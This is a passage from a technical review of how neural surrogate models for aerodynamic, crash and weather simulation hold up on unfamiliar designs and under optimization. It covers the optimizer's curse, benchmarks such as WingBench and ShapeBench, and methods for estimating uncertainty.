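where y_i is the solver's value, ŷ_i the prediction and ȳ the average of the solver's values. A perfect surrogate scores 1. A surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score. On the outermost wings, AB-UPT scored 0.998 for drag.

This was a mild test, though, because the 1,000 wings were still inside the sampled ranges. If points are spread evenly over the ranges of six parameters, 47% of them are within 5% of a limit on at least one parameter, so the training set contained plenty of wings that were nearly as extreme.

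A harder test used one new wing, simulated at 31 angles of attack from −30 to 30 degrees and eight sweep angles from 0 to 70 degrees, whereas the training wings had sweep angles of at most 40 degrees. Over all 248 cases, R² was 0.911 for lift and 0.804 for drag. The predicted trade-off between lift and drag stayed close to the solver's up to an angle of attack of about 20 degrees and a sweep of about 50 degrees, which is 10 degrees beyond the training range. The largest errors came at sweeps of 60 and 70 degrees and at the steepest negative angles of attack. Because drag varies enormously over the range tested, an R² of 0.8 allows errors far too large for choosing between two similar wings.

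The test also provides little evidence about stall as a new mechanism, because the training data already included some separated flow. The reference was a steady solver with a turbulence model that Paischer and colleagues chose because it suits mostly attached flow, so at 20 degrees a surrogate that matches the solver may not match a real wing. They also used AB-UPT's errors to find simulations that might have failed, and removed those that looked wrong on inspection. This is a sensible use of a surrogate, but without the inspection it could remove valid cases that surrogates predict poorly.

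Models did much worse in other tests of new parameter values. *Geometry Matters* (Rabeh, Herron and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models on a standard problem in which a sliding lid stirs the fluid in a box, here with an irregular object inside. The models trained on the middle 80% of Reynolds numbers and were tested on the highest and lowest tenths. Scores run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, where 20 points is roughly a tenfold difference in mean squared error. One of the best models scored 66 with a random split. On the unfamiliar Reynolds numbers, no model scored above 28, and this one scored 23, so its error was more than a hundred times as large as with the random split.

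Rabeh and colleagues also varied the number of training simulations from 240 to 2,400. More data improved the random-split scores but hardly changed the scores on unfamiliar Reynolds numbers. They conclude that extrapolation depends more on the design of the network than on the amount of data. A simpler explanation is that every extra simulation came from the same middle range and so added little information about the extremes.

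*NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less dramatic result from a contest on two-dimensional airfoils. About 240 teams trained surrogates on just 103 simulations at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 5 million. The organizers tested them on 200 simulations inside that range and 496 outside it, at 2 to 3 million and 5 to 6 million. The winning entry scored 0.89 out of 1 inside the range and 0.76 outside it. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the second also includes errors in lift and drag. Both also award points for crossing thresholds, so they don't show how much the errors grew.

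The organizers' baseline, an ordinary neural network, had an error in surface pressure of 0.43 on familiar cases and 0.81 on unfamiliar ones, and its errors in the other flow quantities grew by 40% to 70%. The rank correlation between predicted and true lift, which is 1 when the order is perfect, fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. For drag it was about −0.04 on both test sets, so the baseline was useless for ranking airfoils by drag even on familiar cases. The winning team, from the aerospace company Safran, used Gaussian processes, the modern form of kriging, instead of a neural network. It deformed every airfoil's mesh onto a common shape, aligned the wakes and fitted the Gaussian processes in under ten minutes. With so few examples, preparing the data to suit the physics worked better than using a more flexible model.

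These experiments differ too much to support a rule such as "10% beyond the range is safe". They do suggest an easy precaution, sampling wider ranges than anyone expects to need so that later designs fall inside them.

### New shape families

AB-UPT did far worse on shapes unlike those in its training data. Keum and Warey (2026) tested an enlarged version at General Motors in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*. They had 511 simulations of five vehicle families: a small crossover, a mid-size SUV and three large SUVs. For each test, they trained the model on four families (about 411 simulations) and held out the fifth.

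On the four familiar families, the average drag error was below 8 newtons, or about 2% of total drag. On one held-out large SUV, the average error was 75.9 newtons and R² was −5.27. The predictions for that SUV correlated weakly with the solver's results, with a strong overall bias and a lot of scatter. The SUV was not extremely different from the training data, which included two other large SUVs, and Keum and Warey note that every family overlapped with at least one other in frontal area and drag.

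They then adapted the model to each held-out family with 20 simulations for training and 10 for deciding when to stop, and tested it on the roughly 70 that remained. Three methods gave very different results for the part of drag that comes from pressure:

| Adaptation method | Weights adjusted | Average R² | Range over five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust every weight | 61.5 million | 0.40 | −0.17 to 0.70 |
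| Adjust only the last layers | 6.8 million | −3.54 | −8.96 to 0.45 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 10.1 million | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W is 512 by 512 and r is 64, then B is 512 by 64, A is 64 by 512, and the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 in W. The constant α scales the correction. Every layer can change, including the encoder that represents the shape, but only in a limited way. According to Keum and Warey, adjusting only the last layers fails because the unchanged encoder can't represent the new shape properly.

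The paper attributes the poor results of adjusting every weight to overfitting, since there were over three million weights per training example. That may be right, but the paper's check doesn't settle it. When the training was repeated with smaller steps, the results got worse each time, which would also happen if training had stopped too early. The paper reports no runs with larger steps or more steps. LoRA's advantage in this setting looks real, but the failure of ordinary fine-tuning may be partly due to the training settings.

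Having some simulations of the new vehicle probably matters more than the method. For the SUV with the R² of −5.27, a model trained from scratch on all five families reached 0.77 for total drag with 30 simulations of that SUV and 0.81 with 103. LoRA reached 0.87 with 30. If drag values and errors roughly follow bell curves, an R² of 0.85 means the surrogate puts two random variants of the vehicle in the right order about 87% of the time, which is good enough for screening but not for choosing between similar finalists.

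Fan and colleagues report an even worse failure in a study with fewer cars. Their surrogate is a mixture of experts, in which several small networks each predict the drag and another network sets the weight of each prediction for a given car. They trained it on 120 variants each of a minivan, an SUV and a sedan. On other variants of those three vehicles, the average error was 1.16%, and the surrogate ordered 94% of pairs correctly. On 15 variants of a different sedan, the average error was 14.88% and R² was −18.42.

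The R² of −18.42 is compatible with the other published figures only if one or two very bad predictions account for most of the squared error, so the surrogate's ranking of the designs is more informative. It put 63 of the 105 possible pairs in the right order, when guessing would get about 52 right. The surrogate was therefore close to useless even for ranking, although its training set included a sedan.

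Fan and colleagues next simulated 120 more variants of the new sedan, added another expert and continued the training. The average error fell to 1.84%, R² rose to 0.95, and the surrogate ordered 97 of the 105 pairs correctly. This is useful for a team that will spend months refining that sedan. But the surrogate had also trained on 120 simulations of each original vehicle, so the sedan had in effect become a fourth training vehicle. The team didn't compare it with a surrogate trained only on the 120 new simulations, so it is unknown how much the earlier training helped. All 15 test cars were variants of the same sedan, so the result doesn't show how accurate the surrogate would be on a fifth vehicle. The General Motors study is better evidence of transfer, because its 20 training simulations were far fewer than the hundred or so available for each original family.

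Keum and Warey found that a model adapted to one family of designs does markedly worse on the others, so someone has to choose the right adapter for each design. They also accidentally rescaled the coordinates with the wrong limits once, and R² fell from 0.86 to −30 with no change to the model.

### Learned weather models and record-breaking extremes

Researchers nearly always test engineering surrogates against a solver. Learned weather models do a similar job in forecasting, but researchers can test them against observed weather, including record-breaking heatwaves, which are by definition outside the local historical range.

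*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about how well AI weather models predict extremes. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI models predict record-breaking heat, cold and wind less well than physics-based models. Olivetti and Messori (2024) found AI models slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The studies used different datasets, models, definitions of an extreme and measures of error, any of which can change the ranking.

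In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measure how informative each model's forecasts are after statistical correction, a choice that matters especially for engineering. They convert each single-value forecast, such as tomorrow's temperature, into a probability distribution by fitting past forecasts to past outcomes, assuming only that a higher forecast makes higher temperatures more likely. A model that reliably picks out the hottest days but always predicts them two degrees too cool is therefore not penalized. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking of the models hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds.

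A learned model can underestimate an extreme and still rank cases well. Such a model would be useful for ranking designs but not for deciding whether to accept one. Biegert and colleagues show how well these forecasts could perform after correction, which does not establish that the raw numbers are right.

Newer AI models seem to meet the stricter standard too, at least for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared the ensemble of physics-based forecasts that Europe's weather centre runs with AI models that also issue many possible forecasts. The AI models missed far fewer records, and their probabilities matched both how often extremes occurred and how intense they were. Some also did much better when checked against weather station measurements. The paper leaves open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones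 or extreme rain beyond the historical record, partly because such events are too rare for firm statistics.

This is good evidence that a learned model can extrapolate beyond its training data, but record heat is probably closer to a new parameter value than to a new mechanism. The training data cover the whole globe over decades, and a temperature that breaks the record in one city may be ordinary in another. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, whereas a surrogate's errors on an unbuilt aircraft may go undetected for years.

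### Would larger and more varied training sets solve the problem?

The optimistic argument is that a design is unfamiliar only relative to some dataset, so engineers can keep adding vehicles until almost any new one resembles a few already there. Mistral's crash model only partly supports this, since training on eight vehicles improved it but it still performed poorly on an unfamiliar one. The weather models also support the argument, as their training data is far more varied than that of any surrogate for cars or wings.

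PhysicsX argues most directly that surrogates need diverse training data. It produced 20,486 simulations from 260 base cars and tested its surrogates on cars whose base shape was not in the training set. It says that accuracy on new cars improved steadily as the training data became more diverse, but that leading architectures still generalize poorly to new designs and to results from a different solver. Both statements suit a company that builds large datasets, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the data are proprietary. The claim about diversity is still plausible, and it fits the studies by Fan and colleagues and by General Motors, whose surrogates were trained on only three and four families, respectively.

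When a surrogate must handle new parameter values, the evidence favours widening the parameter ranges in its training data rather than simply adding simulations. In the sliding-lid experiment, a tenfold increase in simulations barely improved accuracy because it added no new Reynolds numbers. Widening the ranges is usually straightforward, provided the solver remains reliable across them.

For new shape families, the number of different base designs in the training data matters more than the total number of simulations. A surrogate trained on hundreds of base cars may well be good enough to screen a conventional new car without adaptation. That is less likely for a blended-wing aircraft or any other design with few similar designs in the training data. Even for cars, 20 or 30 simulations of the new design are well worth running for the improvement that General Motors saw, and they also show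 how wrong the unadapted surrogate was.

Such optimism has little basis for new mechanisms. None of these engineering studies withheld a mechanism from the training data and then tested for it, so the direct evidence is thin, but the rod example shows why adding more of the same data can't be enough. Weather records include effects that no one thought to model, whereas a simulation dataset contains only what the solver can represent, in the conditions somebody chose to run. For example, a million steady simulations of a combustor would still include no instability. Before relying on a surrogate for an unusual design, engineers therefore have to work out which mechanisms the design could trigger and check that both the solver and the training cases include them.

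## What happens when an optimizer searches against a surrogate

An optimizer is a program that searches for the design with the best score. When a surrogate supplies the score, the search tends to end at a design whose score is too high, for two reasons. Picking the highest of many scores favours designs that the surrogate happens to score too high. Changing designs to raise the score also moves the search away from the training data, and errors are usually larger far from that data. The winning design may still be very good, but engineers shouldn't trust its score until they have run the solver on it.

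### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) gave the first effect its name. To derive it, write the surrogate's score for design i as

s_i = y_i + ε_i

where y_i is the solver's value, higher values are better, and ε_i is the surrogate's error. Assume that the error on each design is zero on average, so the surrogate has no bias. Call the truly best design b and the design with the highest score w. Since w won, its score is at least as high as b's, and so

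E[s_w] ≥ E[s_b] = y_b ≥ E[y_w]

where E stands for the average over the possible errors. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, although no design's score is biased before the selection. The two sides are equal only if the truly best design always wins.

Suppose an optimizer scores 10,000 wings, with independent errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. If all the wings are equally good, the winner is just the one with the most flattering error, and the largest of 10,000 such errors averages 3.85σ. If the wings differ in quality, a high score is partly deserved. When the true values also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, the winner's average over-prediction is

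m_N × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

where m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve, or 3.85 for 10,000 draws. If the true values vary twice as much as the errors, τ is 2σ and the over-prediction falls to about 1.7σ.

The over-prediction grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. The chance that a bell-curve error exceeds t standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so the largest of N errors lies near the value of t where N × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln N). This is somewhat too high for realistic N, but the growth with the square root of ln N is right.

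| Candidates | Over-prediction if all are equally good | Over-prediction if true values vary twice as much as errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5σ | 1.1σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 1.7σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 2.2σ |

Smith and Winkler's example has only three options. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some of the example's figures after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. When the three options are equally good, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The shortfall therefore shrinks less than the original paper suggested as the true values move apart, and it often occurs when the choice was right.

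Over-prediction is different from the loss caused by choosing the wrong design, which *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) calls regret. If all 10,000 wings are equally good, the winner's score is off by 3.85σ, but the regret is zero. If the true values vary twice as much as the errors, the winner is on average 6.9σ better than a typical wing and the best available wing is 7.7σ better, so the regret is 0.8σ and the choice achieves 89% of the possible gain.

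The SuperWing surrogate's average drag error of 2.5 counts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 counts if the errors follow a bell curve. If an optimizer chose the wing with the lowest predicted drag from 10,000 equally good wings, that wing would have about 12 counts more drag than predicted. With the wider spread of true values, the chosen wing would have 5.4 counts more drag than predicted and about 2.5 more than the best available wing. Errors of this size are harmless for screening and cause a modest loss in ranking, but they are serious if anyone accepts the wing based on its predicted drag.

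The correction is simple when the spreads are known. In the second example, errors account for a fifth of the scores' variance, so the correction cuts a fifth off each candidate's predicted advantage over the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper from 2007, describes both papers' approach as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such discounts from the data. Applying the same percentage discount to every candidate corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. If unfamiliar designs have larger errors, they get larger discounts and fall in the ranking.

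The assumptions behind these numbers are wrong in ways that both overstate and understate the error. Similar wings share much of their error, so 10,000 variants of one wing behave like far fewer independent candidates. But errors on unfamiliar designs can be far larger than a bell curve fitted to ordinary test errors would predict, and a search can produce many such designs.

### How a search leaves the training data

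The held-out SUV in the General Motors study had an average drag error about ten times that of the familiar vehicles. An optimizer generates its own designs, which can include unfamiliar ones like this. If large errors raise the scores of designs anywhere in the space it searches, it can select one of those designs.

A surrogate's low average error gives little protection against large errors at the design an optimizer picks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated, trained on randomized data and tested on separate data. Yet the setting with the best predicted outcome produces no actual gain. The example is deliberately simple, with one variable to optimize, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables and some regions have little data.

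Mathematicians have proved a stronger version of this for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimize when their values are available on request. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such functions, built by Balkanski and Singer, with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn these functions accurately on average from a manageable number of examples. But no method that uses only those examples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, which is half the range, because the examples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum is.

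This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that wings or cars resemble it. Qian and colleagues also prove that, for several types of problem, it is enough for the model to be accurate at the points the optimizer visits. This is a good argument for running the solver at points along the search path rather than at points spread evenly over the design space.

Another approach is to train the surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their values. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a network to score the best fifth of the known designs above the rest. In a task to shape a simulated four-legged robot, the best design in the training data scored 0.565 on a scale where 1 is the best known result. The best design found using the network scored 0.941, which shows that searching against a surrogate can find designs much better than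 any in its data.

However, that score is for the best of 128 proposals, chosen after a simulator had evaluated them all. It is evidence that the surrogate is good for screening, but little evidence that the design it ranks first is good. On a two-variable test function, Lyu and colleagues also found that ranking errors increased with distance from the data. They conclude that no method can avoid over-optimism when the best designs lie far from the data. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that an upper limit on the error rises with distance, and the error itself may not. Their results on convex functions support the claim better.

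In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design inductors, small metal coils on chips for 5G and radar circuits, and describe a failure they call "optimization illusion". The surrogate is accurate on held-out designs, and the optimizer finds a coil that seems to meet the target almost perfectly. A full electromagnetic simulation then shows that the coil misses the target by a wide margin. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of the coil's quality factor, a measure of how little energy it loses, have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted just enough to miss the specification. An engineer who looked only at the general agreement between the curves would probably approve the coil.

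According to Song and colleagues, the illusion is most common near the limits of achievable performance. This makes sense because engineers want designs at those limits and random sampling produces few of them. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) found the same pattern in power modules, which package high-power transistors on a ceramic layer. The largest errors in predicted ceramic stress occurred at the edges of the design space, and the predictions were too low by about a quarter for the designs that the optimizers chose for their low stress.

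### WingBench and the wings that returned no score

WingBench shows both the strength of a surrogate-driven search and a failure that drag errors don't measure. Each search looks for a wing with a high lift-to-drag ratio at a required lift, averaged over three flight speeds. It may use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 CFD evaluations, one after another. A wing gets no score if the calculation fails at any of the three speeds.

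Meshing caused most of the 4,009 failures among the 6,629 CFD requests. The meshing program stopped without producing a mesh in 2,173 cases, and the mesh failed a quality check in another 557. The flow calculation timed out or crashed in 1,251 cases, and 28 had other causes. The failures are concentrated in the shapes that optimizers propose. They were much rarer in the surrogate's training data, where only about 300 of the 4,544 wings that the SuperWing team attempted gave no valid result at any flight condition. WingBench is stricter, since all three speeds must succeed, but when Yang and colleagues remeshed 1,000 of the original wings with the benchmark's settings, 999 succeeded.

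A network trained only on converged cases doesn't learn which wings the solver can't handle. A failed calculation has no lift or drag, so it can't serve as an ordinary training example, and the training objective doesn't penalize a high score for a wing that would make the solver fail. The network returns a number for any 38 inputs and doesn't lower it to reflect the risk of failure.

Adding a separate failure detector didn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the successes and failures in the original data, then measured how often each rated a random failure as riskier than a random success. Guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored 65% to 71% in tests on the original data, but 41% to 75% on the wings that optimizers proposed, depending on the task and the classifier. The proposed wings were therefore out of distribution for the detector as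 well as the surrogate.

Feedback from CFD during the search worked better. Three of the methods use CMA-ES, an optimizer that draws a batch of designs from a bell-shaped cloud, then shifts and reshapes the cloud towards the designs with the best scores. The first method makes all its surrogate predictions before any CFD and then tests the 32 best wings in order. The second uses each CFD result to decide which wing on a fixed list to test next. The third runs eight batches of surrogate predictions, tests one wing with CFD, and uses the result to change both the choice of wings and the cloud that generates new ones. For comparison, SMAC3 searches with CFD alone. At the middle of the three lift requirements, which the benchmark calls nominal load, the results were:

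| Method | CFD requests that returned a score | Searches that ended with a valid wing | Average lift-to-drag ratio of those wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, no feedback | 26% | 4 of 10 | 33.2 |
| Surrogate, feedback reorders a fixed list | 27% | 4 of 10 | 33.2 |
| Surrogate, feedback changes new proposals | 77% | 10 of 10 | 33.0 |
| CFD only (SMAC3) | 28% | 7 of 10 | 17.0 |

Reordering the list hardly helped because the wings on it shared the same problems. Changing the proposals raised the share of valid results from 26% to 77%, although the third method also spread its surrogate predictions over the search, which may explain part of the gain. Feedback did not solve the problem at low load, where only 4% of the third method's requests returned a score. Differential evolution, an optimizer that combines existing designs and may keep a more varied set of them, reached 29% at low load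 with the same feedback model.

The surrogate was still very useful for screening, because it found a region of excellent wings. When the wings it picked without feedback could be scored, they were among the best in the study and nearly twice as good as those SMAC3 found with 32 CFD evaluations and no surrogate. That comparison isn't entirely fair, since SMAC3 also lacked the 62 earlier CFD results that the other methods received, but the difference is large. The surrogate's average of 33.2 leaves out the six searches that ended without a valid wing, so using it to recommend a single wing without a check would have failed more often than not.

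For the wings that did return scores, the surrogate's predictions were sometimes close and sometimes too high. One AI agent used CMA-ES to search against the surrogate, and its first two wings had predicted ratios of 32.76 and 35.70. CFD gave 32.06 and 33.15, so the over-prediction grew from 2% to 8% as the predicted score rose. In a low-load search, the prediction rose from 18.30 to 19.08 between two wings while the CFD result fell from 16.04 to 15.74. In another search, the surrogate stayed within 0.5% of CFD for three wings in a row. Yang and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each outcome occurs.

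A missing score doesn't prove that a wing is infeasible, because the failures depend on the simulation pipeline's fixed meshing rules and time limits. Most runs that stopped during meshing did so because the program crashed, and time limits account for 31% of the failures among the conventional optimizers. Yang and colleagues reran 1,913 failed shapes with the original SuperWing meshing script, and all but one failed again. When they used 129 layers of cells around the wing instead of 81, 605 of the shapes, nearly a third, produced an acceptable mesh. Those wings may still fail in the flow calculation or perform badly.

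### ShapeBench's airfoils and cars

ShapeBench has optimizers search against surrogates and, where possible, checks the final designs with a slower program. For airfoils, the surrogate is NeuralFoil, whose average drag error on ordinary airfoils can be as low as 0.37%. When optimizers searched for the highest lift-to-drag ratio at one flight condition, NeuralFoil's ratio for the best airfoil differed from the reference value by about 9%. For some other airfoils in the searches, it differed by as much as about 18%.

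Fazliani and colleagues give two reasons. The searches went to the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable, and dividing lift by drag can magnify errors. If predicted lift is 5% too high and predicted drag 4% too low, for example, the ratio is 9% too high. On a different task, minimizing drag over several flight conditions, the error was at most 2.67% for the best designs from every method. Judging a design at several conditions probably helps, since an error in the design's favor at one condition counts for less, but the two tasks also optimize different quantities.

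The reference was XFOIL, the program that produced NeuralFoil's training data, so these gaps are only the surrogate's error. XFOIL is far simpler than full CFD, and its own errors add to the surrogate's.

ShapeBench's passenger-car task had no such check. Its surrogate was trained on 12,000 simulations made with commercial software under a restricted licence, so the benchmark offers no solver for new shapes. Optimizers could vary 20 deformations of the car body to reduce drag. Every optimizer produced cars with very low predicted drag and visibly drooping rears.

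Fazliani and colleagues' diagnostic tool, which combines fixed checks with a language model's assessment, flagged the cars as likely cases of surrogate exploitation. That may be right, but without CFD nobody can tell how wrong the drag figures were. The report also describes low-clearance shapes as aerodynamically favourable and suggests setting a minimum ground clearance at the rear. A drooping car might really have low drag and still be useless on a road. In that case, the mistake was telling the optimizer to seek low drag without including a requirement that any car designer takes for granted, and it would have produced the same cars even with a perfect surrogate.

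### Keeping the search close to known designs

Engineers can make the surrogate's score deliberately pessimistic on unfamiliar designs. One such conservative objective adds a term to the training loss that lowers the scores of designs an optimizer currently favours and raises those of designs in the training data. A simpler version leaves the surrogate alone and has the optimizer maximize

s(x) − κ u(x)

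where u(x) estimates the size of the error, for example from the width of a prediction interval, and κ sets the degree of caution.

Caution of this kind can reject the better design. Suppose a familiar wing has a predicted drag of 250 counts with an uncertainty of 3, and an unusual one has a predicted drag of 240 with an uncertainty of 15. With κ equal to 1, the cautious figures are 253 and 255, so the team chooses the familiar wing. If the predictions are unbiased, the team has accepted 10 more counts of expected drag to avoid a bad surprise. That can be the right choice when nobody will check the wing before building it, but it makes little sense when one more CFD run would show which wing is better.

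A trust region restricts how far the optimizer may move from a design that the solver has already evaluated. The optimizer finds the best-scoring design within a set distance, and the solver evaluates it. The next step depends on the ratio

(improvement according to the solver) / (improvement according to the surrogate)

If the ratio is close to 1, the region moves to the new design and may grow. If it is small or negative, the region shrinks and the search tries again nearby. This method works well for refining a design, and it limits the damage from any one bad prediction. But because the search works by improving its starting design, it is unlikely to get from a conventional airliner to a blended-wing aircraft if the shapes in between are worse than both.

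A validity constraint allows only designs on which the surrogate appears reliable. Affinita, Xu and colleagues tested one in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), where they designed small gliders and their flight manoeuvres together. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, returns a confidence value between 0 and 1 with each prediction, and the constraint required a value of at least 0.6.

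For a short landing, removing the constraint lowered the predicted objective value by 17%, from 192 to 160. The apparent gain came from an airfoil that couldn't be built because its upper surface crossed its lower one. The surrogate's confidence had dropped almost to zero. XFOIL failed at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and the median error at the rest was 13%. With the constraint, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

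The constraint still allowed large improvements. In the long-distance task, the average glide increased from 24 to 60 metres, and the airfoils for gliding and landing ended up with very different shapes. One reason may be that Affinita and colleagues applied the constraint only near the speeds and angles the glider reached. Requiring high confidence at every possible condition would have excluded wings because of conditions they never meet. The test doesn't show whether any good airfoils had a confidence below 0.6, since the search could not return them.

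All three methods need little computation and exclude designs partly because they are unfamiliar. How much a team loses depends on how close the good designs are to the training data. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), searches that used only a low-fidelity surrogate did significantly worse at finding designs that block a band of frequencies. They still found good designs that let a band through, possibly because the training data contained more of that type. Staying close to the data loses a team little if it wants a better version of a common design, but may exclude the designs it wants if it is looking for a new kind.

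### Running the solver during the search

Of these remedies, only solver runs add information about unfamiliar designs. In the power-module study, the team ran the solver on designs the optimizers had selected, added the results to the training data and repeated the search. Two rounds removed most of the error at the knees of the trade-off curves, the designs beyond which a further gain in one property requires a large sacrifice in another. The searches still found no design with lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the database. The solver runs were worthwhile, though, because they indicated that the lower stress predicted earlier was an error.

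Each of those solver runs took 2.9 hours on four processor threads, while a surrogate prediction took milliseconds. In WingBench, 32 average CFD evaluations take about 970 core-hours, while all 4,096 surrogate predictions take little more than an hour. That is manageable for a single wing, but for an AI system that produces thousands of designs for different purposes, it brings back much of the computation that the surrogate was meant to remove.

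Solver feedback can also exclude novel designs. WingBench's feedback method estimates the chance that the solver will return a score for a wing, and prefers wings with a high chance. It therefore learns to avoid shapes that crash the meshing program, including any that would have worked with more layers of cells. When a promising group of designs keeps failing, an engineer should try other solver settings on a few of them before letting the optimizer search elsewhere.

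If the team will build the winning design without another check, it should subtract something from each design's predicted score for uncertainty. If the solver will evaluate the winner first, a mistake wastes one run and an unfamiliar design offers more to learn, so uncertainty can count in a design's favour. WingBench's feedback method adds a small bonus for uncertainty about a wing's score and about the chance that the solver will return one. A sensible team would use such a bonus while it still has solver runs left, reserve a few runs to check its final designs, and recommend only a design that the solver has evaluated.

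## Estimating how wrong a surrogate may be on a new design

Engineers need to estimate the surrogate's error on unsimulated designs before they can lower a design's score to account for uncertainty or decide which designs to send to the solver. Gaussian processes, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout all give error bars, but these can be far too narrow. Engineers can correct them using simulations held back from training. For designs like the held-back ones, the corrected intervals are guaranteed to contain the solver's result at a chosen rate. For designs that an optimizer picked, this guarantee holds only if engineers know how likely the optimizer was to pick each design.

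### Noise and missing knowledge

If a team tests the same model wing twice in a wind tunnel, the two drag readings will differ slightly. More tests give a better estimate of the average, but individual readings will still vary. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as having no simulations of heavily swept wings, and running those simulations reduces it.

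A solver normally gives the same answer when someone runs it twice with the same settings, so a surrogate trained on simulations faces almost no noise. It still makes errors on familiar designs, because no network fits its training data perfectly. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a comparison by the chipmaker Nvidia on cars, airfoils and crashes, write the variance of one type of surrogate as

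σ²_total(x) = σ²_epi(x) + σ²_res(x)

The first term is the epistemic uncertainty at design x, and the second is the typical size of the errors that remain after training. The second term would include noise if the data came from a wind tunnel, but with simulations it reflects only imperfect fitting, which a better network could reduce. A team choosing its next solver runs should generally use the first term, since that is the part new data can shrink.

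### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the results for two designs should resemble each other. Engineers compute the kernel for every pair of training designs, which gives a matrix K, and then for the new design x paired with each training design, which gives a list **k**. If **y** holds the solver's results, measured from their average, then

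prediction = **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **y**

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**

The prediction is a weighted sum of known results. The variance starts at the value it would have without any data and falls by the amount that the training designs explain. With a single training design, the standard deviation is σ_f √(1 − ρ²), where σ_f is its value without data and ρ is the correlation between the two designs. The kernel that Tangsali and colleagues use gives

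ρ = (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r)

where r is the distance between the designs, in units of a length scale fitted to the data. At half a length scale from the training design, the standard deviation is 56% of σ_f. At one length scale it is 85%, and at three it is almost 100%.

The solver's results **y** don't appear in the variance formula. They affect the error bar only through the fitted values of σ_f and the length scale, and these can make it badly wrong. Fitting to the steel rod's straight-line data will give a long length scale, and so a narrow error bar at 1,100 newtons, the load at which the rod buckles.

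Inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, which is far too slow for large meshes. Tangsali and colleagues therefore attach an approximate Gaussian process to the last layer of a network and measure distance between the network's internal features. They trained one such surrogate on fastback cars and applied it to notchbacks and estates. The uncertainty was concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shapes differ, and was highest for the estates. This is the right behaviour, but it isn't guaranteed, because the variance stays low if the network encodes an unfamiliar car much like a familiar one.

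### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions serves as the error bar. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026), a paper on mapping the ground's conductivity from the air, explains that this should work because the training data constrain the networks to similar predictions nearby, while farther away each network extrapolates differently. The paper's method uses five networks and gives a warning when their spread exceeds the 95th percentile of the spreads on familiar cases.

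The spread can miss most of the error, though. The error of network m on design x has two parts:

f_m(x) − y(x) = b(x) + d_m(x)

Here b is the average error of all the networks, and d_m is the difference between network m's error and that average. The spread depends only on the d_m. Adding networks averages out the d_m but does not reduce b. Since the networks share the same training examples, architecture and objective, they tend to make the same mistakes, such as smoothing away the same stress peak. Ten networks trained on the rod below 900 newtons would probably all continue the straight line above that load.

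*Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) measured both parts of the error, the part shared by all the networks and the part peculiar to each, in one set of surrogates. The part peculiar to each network made up less than a tenth of the squared error, and the correlation between the spread of the predictions and their error was 0.08. Mixing different architectures in the ensemble did not help. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, ten networks were trained on 85 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a barrier. The band of two standard deviations around their average prediction should contain the solver's result about 95% of the time. For one held-out crash it did so at only 5% of the time steps, because the networks' displacement predictions were close together but slightly wrong.

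Results elsewhere are better. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) found correlations between spread and error above 0.5 for plain fully connected networks, and below 0.5 for networks that step a compressed state forward in time. How well the spread indicates error therefore has to be tested for each surrogate.

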